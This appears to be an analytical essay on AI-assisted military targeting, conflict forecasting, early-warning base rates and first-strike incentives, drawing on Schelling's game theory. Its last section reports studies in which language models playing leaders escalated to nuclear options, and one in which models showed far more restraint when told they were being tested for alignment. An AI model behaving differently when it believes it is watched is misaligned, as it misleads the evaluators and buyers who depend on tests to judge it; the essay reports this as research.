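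Shabibi draws a more cautious conclusion than the headline of the version in The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026). He acknowledges that other factors contributed, and calls it "nigh impossible" to establish the role of AI in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. He concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, and that a programme meant to find more targets would be expected to lead to more strikes. Both conclusions are fair, but the study cannot show that fewer civilians would have died without Maven. Without it, commanders who wanted more strikes under looser rules might have carried them out with worse information.

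### Can better data protect civilians?

A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". In principle, such technology can protect civilians, because an attacker who knows where they are can choose another target, a smaller bomb or a different hour. For example, a school is much less likely to end up on a target list if it is marked as a school on the map.

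The best support for the view that AI can reduce civilian harm comes from studies of past mistakes. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022) examined thousands of incidents over about 15 years, including in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen, to identify how civilians came to be harmed. In one case, a pilot connected information about a threat with the wrong location and hit civilians and friendly forces. Software that kept each report attached to its coordinates might have prevented this, but data-fusion software can make the same kind of mistake by linking a radio signal to the wrong vehicle. The report identifies errors that AI could reduce but does not show that AI has reduced them.

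Minab offers some support as well. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to compare target lists automatically with public services such as Google Maps and send any anomalies to a person. Such a check would be cheap and would probably have flagged the school. But a country has many military buildings near shops, clinics and schools, so a sensitive check could produce hundreds of alerts just before a campaign. If CNN's sources are right, officials in a hurry had already ignored similar warnings.

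Albergotti compares military AI with self-driving cars, which cause some terrible accidents but, in his view, far fewer fatal ones than human drivers. The comparison is doubtful because car companies can count crashes and miles driven, while armed forces rarely publish equivalent figures. Safer cars also do not usually lead people to drive far more, whereas Albergotti notes that automation makes more strikes possible and could "make deadly errors at scale". Total civilian deaths could therefore rise even if each strike killed fewer civilians on average.

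Even well-known cases can be hard to classify. Kahn and colleagues blame the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 on a crew that overruled correct software. According to Lawfare, the ship's Aegis system marked the airliner with a fighter jet icon, and the crew trusted the icon despite contrary data, such as the aircraft's size. In both accounts, the ship had data that could have saved the passengers, but the accounts differ on whether the crew trusted the machine too little or too much. The disaster therefore should not count heavily for either side.

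The overall toll in Iran does little to show whether AI-assisted targeting led to more or fewer civilian deaths. Vision of Humanity cites a human rights group's count of more than 1,700 civilian deaths, and American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. That is about 0.13 deaths per target, a quarter of the later Somali figure. The difference should not be credited to the platform, because Israeli strikes caused some of the deaths, a target is not the same as a strike, and Iran's internet shutdown made casualties hard to record. The kinds of target also differed, and an air defence site in open country puts fewer people at risk than a car in a village.

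### What would settle the question?

Researchers would need a record of each strike showing whether AI had found, labelled or ranked the target, how old the information was, and how long people spent reviewing it, along with an independent assessment of who died. With enough records, they could compare strikes with and without AI that were of the same kind, under the same rules and in similar places. They could then estimate AI's effect on civilian deaths per strike separately from its effect on the number of strikes.

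The US military itself may not know which civilian deaths involved AI-assisted targeting. In February 2024 an American missile in al-Qaim, Iraq, killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who had stepped outside after hearing noise overhead. The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026) reports that Central Command's chief technology officer said later that month that Maven's algorithms had helped to identify the targets of 85 strikes carried out the night al-Rawi died. The military eventually accepted that it had killed him and sent his family condolences. When journalists asked whether AI had been involved, Central Command replied that it had "no way of knowing" whether his death resulted from one of those 85 strikes. Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law, took this to mean that the military cannot trace the information that led to a strike.

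A fair study would also have to count attacks that were called off. If Palantir's new checks lead an officer to remove a clinic from a target list, casualty monitors have no deaths to record. Such cases could be the strongest evidence in the platforms' favour, and armed forces could publish how many targets they withdrew after finding they were civilian sites without revealing their locations. It would be nearly as useful to know how many other entries on the Iran target list proved wrong when analysts rechecked them after Minab.

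The Pentagon can release casualty findings when the law requires it. In a report mandated by Congress, it accepted that two attacks in Yemen in 2025 killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). A study of AI-assisted targeting would need to include many strikes, because two attacks like these can outweigh hundreds that harm no civilians.

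*US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. Anyone repeating the Somalia comparison for the current campaign, which has already set a record for strikes in a year, would have to rely on local reports of civilian deaths.

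## Can such systems predict an attack?

The people who put the Minab school on a target list were wrong about what the building was, which they could have checked. A warning of attack, by contrast, concerns something that has not happened yet. People use "prediction" for several different tasks. The easiest is detecting preparations that are already visible, such as tanks leaving their barracks. Estimating the risk of violence in a place over the coming weeks or months is harder, and inferring what an opponent intends to do is the hardest.

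Data help most with detecting preparations for an attack, which sensors can record and analysts can recheck. The risk of war cannot be observed directly, but past wars provide many examples to learn from, and forecasters can compare thousands of forecasts with what happened. Data help least with intentions. Leaders hide them, may not have decided what to do, and may change their minds when they see how the other side responds. Surprise attacks are also too rare for software to learn much from them.

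fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* counts the US government's anticipation of Russia's invasion of Ukraine as a success. Satellite images of the Russian build-up were public for months beforehand, yet governments that could all see the troops still disagreed about whether Russia would invade.

### Noticing preparations sooner

The boldest official claim about early warning came from the Global Information Dominance Experiments, begun in December 2020 by US Northern Command, the headquarters responsible for defending the American homeland. The first was a table-top exercise that tested AI alerts about the movements of a major power's forces, according to U.S. Northern Command (2021). The second, in March 2021, tested three software decision aids alongside a live flying exercise. The third, from 8 to 15 July 2021, involved all 11 combatant commands. Its scenario concerned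 threats to supply routes such as the Panama Canal, and much of the experiment is classified, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Exercise Tests DOD's Integrated Deterrence* (2021).

General Glen VanHerck, who led the command, told reporters that software learns how many cars are usually in a car park at a site that matters to a competitor. When the number changes by more than a set amount, the software raises an alert, and someone points a satellite at the site for a closer look. VanHerck said this gave warning of "not minutes and hours, I'm talking days", according to the transcript in Military Online's *NORTHCOM Commander Gen. Glen D. VanHerck Conducts Press Briefing* (2021). The War Zone's *The Pentagon Is Experimenting With Using Artificial Intelligence* (2021) compared the idea to *Minority Report*, a film in which police arrest people for crimes before they commit them.

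VanHerck's explanation was more modest. He said the information already existed, but an analyst might not have looked at the satellite image until later, whereas software could process it within minutes. If a car park fills up on Monday and an analyst would not have opened the image until Thursday, the software detects the change three days sooner without predicting anything. This is valuable, and much more believable than the claim that software can foresee wars. But a full car park, like a Russian column near Estonia, can have more than one explanation, and neither official announcement gives the number of correct alerts.

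A reporter asked VanHerck whether such a system might become a self-fulfilling prophecy. He thought the opposite, because early warning would give leaders time to make a phone call or position forces as a deterrent. Moving forces in response to an alert may set off the other side's alerts, though a phone call seems harmless.

In 2019 and 2020, as American troops were leaving Afghanistan, American military intelligence officers there developed Raven Sentry, a system that warned of insurgent attacks. It combined records of past attacks with unclassified information such as weather, news reports, social media posts and commercial satellite images. Colonel Thomas Spahr, who served on the intelligence staff there, later put its accuracy at about 70 percent by October 2020, similar to that of human analysts, and said it worked much faster. The work ended with the American withdrawal in 2021.

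The 70 percent figure apparently refers to how often an attack followed when the system rated one as likely. It does not show how many attacks the system missed. It also depends on the area and period each warning covered, since a warning for a whole province over a fortnight is much easier to get right than one for a particular police post on a particular night. Insurgents were attacking somewhere in Afghanistan almost every day, which made the task easier than predicting the start of a war. The figure could also understate the system's accuracy, because insurgents might call off an attack if a garrison received a warning and reinforced its post, and the warning would then be counted as a false alarm.

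### Forecasting where people will die

The systems with the best public records predict conflict deaths. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University run the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), which uses data on past violence, economies, climate, geography and political institutions to issue monthly forecasts up to three years ahead. PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026) reports that the British, German and Canadian governments use the forecasts for internal planning, though PRIO rarely learns how.

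VIEWS correctly identified seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six of the ten in 2023, according to PRIO (2025). This is a respectable record, but many wars last for years, so copying the previous year's list would probably get several right too. For 2026, VIEWS forecast the most battle deaths in Ukraine (28,300), followed by Palestine/Israel (7,700) and Sudan (4,300). Burkina Faso came tenth with 1,200. Iran was not in the top ten, but the United States and Israel attacked it within three months. More than 1,700 civilian deaths have been counted there, so Iran probably belonged on the list. The omission is understandable, since the decision to attack was made in Washington and Jerusalem and no data on Iran's economy or climate could have revealed it.

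VIEWS has also organised contests that test many forecasting methods on the same task. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) reports that in an earlier contest most models did worse, on common measures, than a forecast of no change. Even sophisticated models tended to miss outbreaks in places that had been peaceful. In the next contest, 13 teams submitted forecasts for July 2024 to June 2025 before the period began. By February 2025, according to PRIO, a simple benchmark called Conflictology ranked first for both countries and smaller areas. It uses the death counts from the past 12 months as the range of possible future counts.

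More elaborate methods can beat such benchmarks, but not by much on the usual scores. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2025) divided Africa and the Middle East into squares about 55 kilometres across and estimated a range of possible death tolls for each square and month. It ranked first among the entries for these small areas. In tests on 2018 to 2023, the main error score of its best-known version was between about 1 and 12 percent lower than that of a forecast of zero deaths in every square and month.

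That result is better than it sounds, because fewer than 0.4 percent of the squares record a death in an average month. A forecast of no deaths anywhere would therefore be right for nearly every square, but useless. Simulations by Mittermaier and colleagues suggest that small differences in the score reflect sizable differences in quality. They also found that their models, like other systems, were better at predicting where people would die than when. This is a serious limitation for anyone considering a pre-emptive attack, which depends on when the enemy will act.

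*Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) reports that an older version of VIEWS did very well on one measure and poorly on another when forecasting fighting that involved a state. Given one violent and one peaceful square at random, the system ranked the violent one as riskier about 92 percent of the time. But its average precision, roughly the share of its warnings that were right across strict and loose alarm settings, was only 0.27. Random guessing would have scored about 0.005, so the system did some 50 times better than chance, but nearly three in four of its warnings were still wrong. A newer neural network that used only the pattern of past violence scored 0.30. The network's precision fell from about 0.6 at the start of the forecast period to below 0.25 three years later.

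One reason for the false warnings is that the models assign risk to areas around places with recent fighting. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) shows that VIEWS forecast more than seven deaths in each of 19 squares on the Kenya–Somalia border in the first half of 2023, but only seven squares had that many. An aid agency deciding where to store food could tolerate such errors, but an air force choosing where to strike could not.

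Corrado Scognamillo, of the UN Development Programme's crisis-risk unit, told The Economist (*Cloudy, with a chance of revolt*, 2026) that his team finds three public models useful only once a conflict is under way. He considers all models unreliable at predicting a new one. He also warned that forecasts of unrest, whether right or wrong, would tempt some regimes to crack down pre-emptively.

RAND has tried to forecast political events more directly. In May 2026 its AI system gave a 20 percent chance that Iran's regime would collapse or be replaced by the end of the year. The Economist notes that the system made this forecast without classified intelligence or the usual human vetting. The outcome in Iran will not show whether 20 percent was right. To test that, RAND would need many such forecasts and would have to check whether about one in five of the events rated at 20 percent occurred.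 Anthony Vassalo, who runs the programme, told Fortune (2026) that the results should also show how sanctions or diplomacy would change the odds. This is harder, because data can show that sanctions often precede unrest without showing whether they cause it.

### Why most warnings of rare attacks are false

How far to trust a warning depends on the base rate, which is how often attacks happen at all:

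share of warnings that are right = (hit rate × base rate) ÷ [(hit rate × base rate) + (false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))]

Suppose a system warns of 90 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of quiet days. If an attack comes on one day in 100, then 10,000 days contain 100 attacks and 9,900 quiet days. The system gives 90 correct warnings and 495 false ones, so about 15 percent of its warnings are right. If an attack comes on one day in 10,000, a million days also contain 100 attacks, but the same system gives 90 correct warnings and 49,995 false ones, so only about 0.2 percent are right.

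The lower base rate is more realistic for attacks that start wars. Between its founding in 1948 and October 2023, Israel suffered two major surprise attacks, in 1973 and 2023, or about one every 14,000 days. If an attack came one day in 10,000, the system could raise a false alarm only about once in 30 years for even half of its warnings to be right. A year or two of testing could not show that a new system was that reliable.

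A warning deserves more weight when troops have already gathered at a border, because an attack is already more likely in a crisis. Confirmation from a second source also helps if the sources are independent, meaning that an error in one doesn't make an error in the other more likely. The table uses the same hit and false-alarm rates for both sources. In the last column, the sources share some data, so the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms.

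| Chance of attack before any warning | After one warning | After two independent warnings | After two warnings with shared data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 67% | 97% | 78% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 77% | 25% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 3% | 0.3% |

If the second source only copies the first, the chance of attack does not rise. Copying can be hard to spot on a platform that combines many feeds. A news report, a burst of social media posts and a rise in a conflict database may all come from one journalist's mistake, but three icons on a map will look like three pieces of evidence. It is also useful to know when an independent source detects nothing. At a base rate of one in 100, that result would lower the chance of attack after the first warning from 15 percent to about 2 percent.

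### The false alarm of September 1983

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was in command of Serpukhov-15, a bunker where the Soviet military monitored its early-warning satellites. The Soviet Union was also watching for a Western nuclear attack through an intelligence programme called RYAN. The early-warning system reported one American missile, then another, until it had reported five (Sweeney, 2022, *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*).

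The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds. According to armscontrol.ru, a Russian website on arms control, the number of reported launches grew as different clouds began to reflect the light. The five reports did not confirm one another, because the same kind of sensor made the same error each time. Ground radar could check the reports independently, but only minutes later, when any missiles would have come within range. It showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today.

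Petrov judged that the alarm was false because he distrusted the satellites and reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He was right, but he was inferring intention from the number of missiles and could have been wrong, since an attacker might fire a few missiles first to destroy the enemy's command posts. The radar was better evidence, but it could help only if people were willing to wait for it.

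### The missed warning of October 2023

Israel failed to anticipate Hamas's attack on 7 October 2023, although Israeli intelligence had obtained Hamas's plan for a mass invasion, known as "Jericho Wall". Ynet's *How Hamas outsmarted Israel* reports that the plan reached intelligence in 2018 and that officials dismissed it as unrealistic, but Ynet's *IDF operations chief left in the dark on Hamas’ Oct. 7 plan* reports that Unit 8200 uncovered it more than a year before the attack and produced a report in 2022. The head of the military's operations division never received a briefing on it. IDA, an American defence research institute, records that shortly before the attack a sergeant in Unit 8200 emailed senior officers to warn that Hamas had rehearsed the plan and that it was "no longer a plan only on paper".

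More signs appeared in the last two days before the attack. Hamas members gradually activated 45 SIM cards, but agents dismissed this because a similar number had become active a year earlier, according to Michigan Public (2025). At 3:03 a.m. on the day of the attack, Shin Bet, the domestic security service, told other agencies that the phones and other signs could point to an offensive. It sent a team south, but the team was far too small to stop the attack. Ynet's *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* describes a military inquiry that found intelligence officials had a plausible explanation for each of five signs, mostly that similar things had happened before.

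This was base-rate reasoning, and it was sensible for any one sign. Suppose such an attack comes on one night in 1,000 and each sign is three times as common before an attack as on an ordinary night. One sign raises the chance of an attack to only 0.3 percent, but five independent signs raise it to about 20 percent. Officials who explain away the signs one at a time can therefore badly underestimate the danger, even if each judgment is reasonable. The signs were probably not independent, however, because a Hamas exercise could have produced all five. Software that added them up as separate evidence would have correctly warned of danger that night, but would also have raised false alarms during exercises.

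The plan and the sergeant's email were better clues to what the activity meant. A fused platform might have put them on the same screen as the SIM card data, which is a fair argument for such software. But it would not have removed the belief that Hamas did not want war, which DW reports as a key misconception. An analyst who believed this would have read the same screen as evidence of an exercise. Israeli planners had also expected an invasion through at most eight points on the border, but Hamas used more than 60 routes. A model trained on earlier raids would have had no example of an attack on that scale.

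Hamas tried to sustain the belief by publicly seeking a ceasefire while it prepared. An opponent can deceive software in much the same way. An army that knows the cars at its bases are being counted can keep the count low by bringing people in by bus. It can also fill the car parks every month until analysts stop taking the alerts seriously. Repeated exercises have the same effect, even unintentionally.

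Other gaps in the data involve no deception. Conflict databases rely largely on news reports, so a district that journalists cannot reach may look peaceful. Mittermaier and colleagues add that governments sometimes misreport economic and political data, and that information about important people's motives is often missing. A system without access to a leader's private orders may rely on past behaviour instead, which is least helpful when the leader has decided to do something new.

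An uncertain warning can still be useful. SCSP (2025), an American group that promotes AI for national security, proposes that analysts treat model outputs as data points to compare with other evidence rather than as finished intelligence. On the night of 6 October, even a 5 percent chance of invasion would have justified waking every soldier on the Gaza border, because a false alarm would have meant only some lost sleep.

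## Why might better data make striking first more attractive?

How sure a government needs to be before it acts on a warning depends on what it would lose by acting on a false one or ignoring a true one. A false alarm that only puts a garrison on alert does little harm, but one that leads to an attack can start a war. Data platforms can change these potential losses as well as the warning itself, so they could make a first strike more attractive even if the enemy has done nothing new.

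### A threshold for striking first

Let p be the probability that an enemy attack is coming. Let B be the loss that a government avoids by striking first if an attack is coming, and C the cost of striking when none was. Striking first has an expected benefit of p × B and an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, so it pays when

p > C ÷ (B + C)

The table applies this to some invented numbers, on any common scale of harm.

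| Situation | B | C | Striking first pays if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow targeting | 20 | 80 | 0.80 |
| Fast targeting | 60 | 80 | 0.57 |
| Fast targeting with promised precision | 60 | 40 | 0.40 |

Fast targeting increases the benefit of striking first because a slow first strike might destroy only a few missile launchers before the rest move or fire, while a fast one might reach most of them. If analysts put the chance of attack at 60 percent, a government with slow targeting could be better off holding back and one with fast targeting could be better off striking, even though both have the same evidence about the enemy.

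The last row applies better to a raid than to a war. If a drone strike kills a man wrongly suspected of planning a bombing, a smaller warhead spares his neighbours, and C falls. If a government attacks a country that had no plans to attack it, most of C comes from the war that follows, which precise missiles do much less to reduce. But leaders act on their own estimate of C, and a supplier's promise of precision could lower that estimate in both cases.

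The model's most important omission is the option to wait for more information. With fast targeting and a 60 percent chance of attack, striking now has an expected benefit of 36 and an expected loss of 32, a net gain of 4. If the government could instead wait a day for a satellite image that would settle the question, it would strike only if an attack really was coming, for an expected gain of 36 minus whatever it risks by waiting. Waiting would be better unless there was more than an 89 percent chance that a coming attack would land before the image arrived. If the image were right only four times in five, that figure would be 64 percent. Crossing the threshold therefore shows only that striking now is better than never striking.

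Governments also have less drastic options than attacking, such as dispersing aircraft, reinforcing a border or calling the other government. The model assumes that the enemy will or won't attack regardless of what anyone else does, but a real enemy is also watching and has its own threshold for attacking.

### Reciprocal fear

In the classic account of this problem, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational players could become victims of their expectations about each other. The paper later became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), first published in 1960.

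The chapter opens with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. It seems a small fear on each side could grow into a large one this way.

Schelling tested this intuition with a simple game. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack is worth 0.5, suffering one is worth −0.5, and a simultaneous attack is worth 0. Each side also has some chance of attacking for no good reason, and both sides know that chance. Wrongly attacking and wrongly holding back each lower a side's payoff by 0.5, so C ÷ (B + C) gives a threshold of 0.5, and a side does better to attack if the other is more likely than not to attack.

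In this game, the two sides' fears do not build on each other. If each side has a 20 percent chance of attacking without reason, both hold back, because each can see that 20 percent is too little to make the other strike in self-defence. If either side's chance is above 50 percent, both attack. The risk can still add up over a long crisis. A 10 percent chance of an unprovoked attack at every turn comes to 52 percent over seven turns, and a player who foresees this will attack at once.

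Faster targeting on one side can lower both sides' thresholds. Suppose two hostile neighbours, North and South, each have a threshold of 0.8. North buys a targeting platform that raises its B from 20 to 60, so its threshold falls to 0.57. South has bought nothing, but it now has more to lose from a surprise attack by North. If that raises South's B from 20 to 40, its threshold falls to 0.67. South also has reason to think an attack is more likely, because it knows that North now needs less evidence to strike.

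North may even end up worse off. In one of Schelling's examples, a country faces an opponent with a 60 percent chance of attacking without reason. The country would prefer to strike because it might achieve surprise. Its opponent knows this and attacks too, and both score 0. If the country were visibly incapable of surprise, it would hold back, and both would do better. Schelling concluded that a country in this position should visibly weaken its own capacity for surprise, or even pay to improve its opponent's alert system.

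When warning systems can make mistakes, each side's fear of attack does increase the other's, as people intuitively expect. A side that feels more threatened will demand less evidence before it responds, so that it doesn't miss a real attack. This makes it more likely to respond to a false alarm, which puts the other side in more danger, so the other side also demands less evidence. Both would be safer if they agreed to require more evidence before responding. If they are equally unlikely to attack deliberately and must have identical systems, Schelling's model implies that they might do best with no warning system at all.

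Such an agreement would be difficult to enforce, because neither side can see what instructions the other has given its staff. Software makes this worse, because inspectors can count radars, but a platform's alert threshold may be just one number in a settings menu.

The danger is greater with nuclear weapons because countries rely on submarines and mobile launchers to survive a first strike and retaliate. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) review the worry that advanced AI could find and destroy these forces. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat even a superintelligent system. Rendall and colleagues point out that unfounded worries about a first strike might still make states "quick on the trigger in a crisis". They discuss AI far more capable than today's targeting platforms, but their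 point about fear also applies to existing systems, because South has to guess what North's software can do.

A frightened government may also automate part of its response. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) describe the Soviet Dead Hand system. Once switched on, it monitored sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had lost contact with the leadership, it gave officers in a protected bunker the authority to launch. Such a system discourages a first strike by making retaliation more likely, but it also makes a faulty sensor more dangerous. Schwartz and Horowitz's survey experiments with British members of parliament and the public found some, though inconsistent, evidence that automation makes nuclear threats more credible. Governments may therefore have a reason to automate even if they understand the risk.

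### Acting on possibilities

Schelling's players estimate the danger and then decide what to do. Some critical theorists, who study how institutions exercise power, argue that modern security agencies do not work like this.

Louise Amoore, a political geographer, argues in the 2013 book *The Politics of Possibility* that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments increasingly acted on dangers that were merely possible. Many of Amoore's examples come from border control, where software combines fragments of data about a traveller, such as how they paid for a ticket, into a risk score. Amoore compares the score to a financial derivative, which traders can buy and sell without caring much about the underlying asset. An official can likewise act on a score without knowing whether the fragments really describe the traveller. The score also hides the doubts and choices that went into it.

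The threshold model can express part of Amoore's account. If the feared loss is 99 times as bad as a wrong strike, the threshold is 1 percent, so a sufficiently terrible possibility can justify acting on almost any suspicion. Amoore might reject this translation, because in her account officials are not estimating small probabilities. But researchers could test whether scores have the effect she describes by giving officers the same facts with and without a score and comparing their decisions. No experiment would settle whether this amounts to a new kind of politics, because that is a matter of interpretation.

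The Canadian philosopher Brian Massumi makes the more radical claim, in his 2015 book *Ontopower*, that pre-emption produces the threat it is meant to stop. He uses "pre-emption" to include much of what is more strictly called preventive attack. He is thinking of cases like Iraq, where an invasion that its supporters presented as part of a war on terrorism gave terrorists a new place to fight. Schelling's two sides are already enemies, though both would prefer peace, whereas Massumi argues that an attack can create new enemies.

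Researchers could test this by comparing recruitment and violence in places an armed force struck and in similar places it did not. This would be difficult because armed forces tend to strike where violence is already rising. Massumi also argues that nothing can disprove a threat of this kind. If the enemy turns out to have no weapons, officials can say he would have built them if he could. This is a fairly good observation about how people argue, and researchers could check it by asking officials, before an attack, what evidence would change their minds.

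In her 2020 article *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy*, the anthropologist of technology Lucy Suchman separates a weapon's ability to hit what it is aimed at from the attacker's ability to tell who or what is there. Data platforms are meant to improve identification, but she argues that the data already reflect the military's categories and assumptions, so collecting more data may not correct them. The bombing of the school in Minab fits her distinction, since the missiles apparently hit the building that planners had chosen.

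Her argument is the easiest of the three to test, because armed forces could count how many targets had been labelled correctly. It is also relevant to the last row of the table of thresholds. Suppose leaders believe that precision has cut C from 80 to 40, but the software identifies targets no better than before and C is still 80. With a 50 percent chance of attack, they would expect a net gain of 10 from striking first, when they should expect a loss of 10.

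### Why better data might prevent a first strike

In the same model, better information can make striking first less attractive if it corrects fears that were too high. Suppose the enemy is about to attack in 20 out of 200 crises. A fearful government with fast targeting puts the chance of attack at 60 percent every time. That is above its threshold of 57 percent, so it strikes in all 200 crises, 180 of them by mistake.

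Suppose the government now has a system that detects 90 percent of coming attacks and raises a false alarm in 5 percent of the other crises. Without an alarm, the government's estimate of the chance of an attack falls to about 14 percent, and it holds back. It strikes only in the 27 crises with an alarm, including nine in which no attack was coming.

Without the system, a calm government that correctly puts the chance of attack at 10 percent would never strike. With the system, an alarm raises its estimate to 67 percent, so it strikes in the same 27 crises and makes the same nine mistakes. In the model, this is worthwhile because 18 of the strikes forestall a real attack, but the other nine hit countries that were not going to attack.

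| Government | First strikes without the warning system | First strikes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Fearful: assumes a 60 percent chance of attack | 200, of which 180 are mistakes | 27, of which 9 are mistakes |
| Calm: assumes a 10 percent chance of attack | 0 | 27, of which 9 are mistakes |

If the calm government had slow targeting and a threshold of 80 percent, it would still hold back at an estimate of 67 percent. It would strike first only if it had both good warning and fast targeting, which is a reason to be wary of putting both on one platform. However, warnings of rare attacks are usually much less reliable than the one in this example.

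Better warning can also give leaders more time. Schwartz and Horowitz note the argument that more accurate and timely detection of a nuclear attack would let leaders consider their response carefully. A platform can also make waiting safer if it helps a country scatter its aircraft and hit back within minutes, because the country then loses less by letting the enemy move first. Cutting B from 20 to 10 raises the threshold for striking first from 0.8 to 0.89.

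The effect of speed depends on whether it helps more with a first strike or with surviving one. A shared map helps with both. An armed force that buys fast targeting but neglects shelters, spare runways and air defence will have more reason to strike first than one that buys all four.

Openness is the other part of the case that better data is stabilising. Schelling praised the American "open skies" proposal of 1955 because it reflected the idea that a country should want its enemy to see that it is not preparing an attack. In a Cold War essay in the journal *Dædalus*, Schelling (2005) describes a field of "military collaboration with potential enemies" to make war less likely. Data platforms could help with such collaboration, and Rendall and colleagues suggest that advanced AI might help to monitor arms control agreements. Openness can also deter an attacker who depends on surprise. If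 NATO tells Moscow that it has seen a Russian column moving towards Estonia, Russia gains less by continuing. But disclosure doesn't always work, and it did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine in 2022.

An image showing that a country's missile launchers are in their garages also shows where to bomb them. Sharing the image is reassuring only if enough of the country's forces could survive an attack. This is why Schelling cared less about whether two sides were equally strong than about whether each could still retaliate after the other struck first.

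### Simulations with language models

Several researchers have made language models play national leaders and decide whether to attack. This work matters because officers already ask such models questions through MSS, but the results are weak evidence about what governments would do.

In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to rate its willingness to invade from 0 to 100 in five scenarios. He varied seven conditions, such as the chance of victory and the expected civilian deaths, and ran all 128 combinations 100 times each. One scenario is called a "preemptive war", but it concerns a country that may be rebuilding weapons of mass destruction, so it is a preventive war.

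The average score in that scenario was 32.7. A high chance of victory and strong public support each added about 24 points, while high civilian casualties subtracted only 6. A closing window of opportunity added less than 3, which suggests that time pressure had little effect. However, Chupilkin tested other models only on a different scenario, about spheres of influence, where a closing window added 19 points for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5.

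AI companies have long since replaced these models. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) repeated a simpler version of the experiment with 20 newer ones, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. Their average willingness to start a war was 20.7, and the chance of success was the most important factor for 17 of the 20. When he added a sentence to the prompt telling the models that they were being tested for alignment with human values, the average fell to 7.3, and civilian casualties became the most important factor for 12. A buyer who openly tests a model for safety might therefore see more restraint than the model will show in later use.

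Neither experiment varied how likely the enemy was to attack, which is p in the threshold model. In the newer one, the war was meant only to make another government change its policy. The experiments do suggest that the models respond strongly to a promise of success, which a faster targeting system offers.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) comes closer to a real crisis. Three models played 21 games as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At each turn, both sides chose an action at the same time, from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the side that escalated further generally gained territory. Nine games had no deadline except a distant limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and this reversed which models won.

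| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

*These figures leave out the games in which a model played against itself.*

GPT-5.2 was restrained when there was always another turn, but escalated sharply when a deadline made defeat final. This fits the threshold model, since a deadline removes the option to wait. But Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the scenarios themselves may have caused some of the change.

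One of the deadline scenarios was about fear of a first strike. Each model's prompt stated that its opponent was preparing a massive nuclear attack, that the side striking first would probably survive and that the side that hesitated faced annihilation. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war by the fourth turn. This is hardly surprising, because the prompt made an attack highly likely and the benefit of striking first enormous.

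Claude Sonnet 4 began the same scenario by returning its forces to their original positions. Its written reasoning cited another part of the briefing, which rated confidence in the intelligence as only moderate, with significant gaps. It won the game. This is an encouraging example of a model taking account of uncertainty in its data, but it is only one game, and the briefing stated the uncertainty. A fused display that left it out would have given the model less reason to hold back.

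The rules also affect how dangerous a model looks. GPT-5.2 crossed Payne's threshold for tactical nuclear use in every game with a deadline, although some of the actions above that threshold are threats rather than strikes. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 and the seven other models tested each recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 percent of their answers to escalation scenarios. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8 to 22 percent of answers depending on the model. The benchmark used single multiple-choice questions with no territory to win.

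Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, and for 24 percent of them a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. When added sentences described a threat to the state's survival and raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike, three of the eight models chose nuclear options more often, by 4 to 8 percentage points. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) changed only the language of the prompt, and Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. An officer who asks a question only once, in one language, would not see how much the answers vary.

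Models can also produce different assessments of whether an attack is coming. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) tested several models on the same information from before the outbreak of a real conflict. Most produced assessments that events were moving towards open war, with an emphasis on the military build-up. Other models' outputs described the build-up as a bargaining tactic and the continuing negotiations as a sign that diplomacy could still work. If a platform used one of these models to summarise a crisis, the choice of model could determine whether the estimated chance of attack exceeded a government's threshold.

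## Have such systems led governments to strike first?

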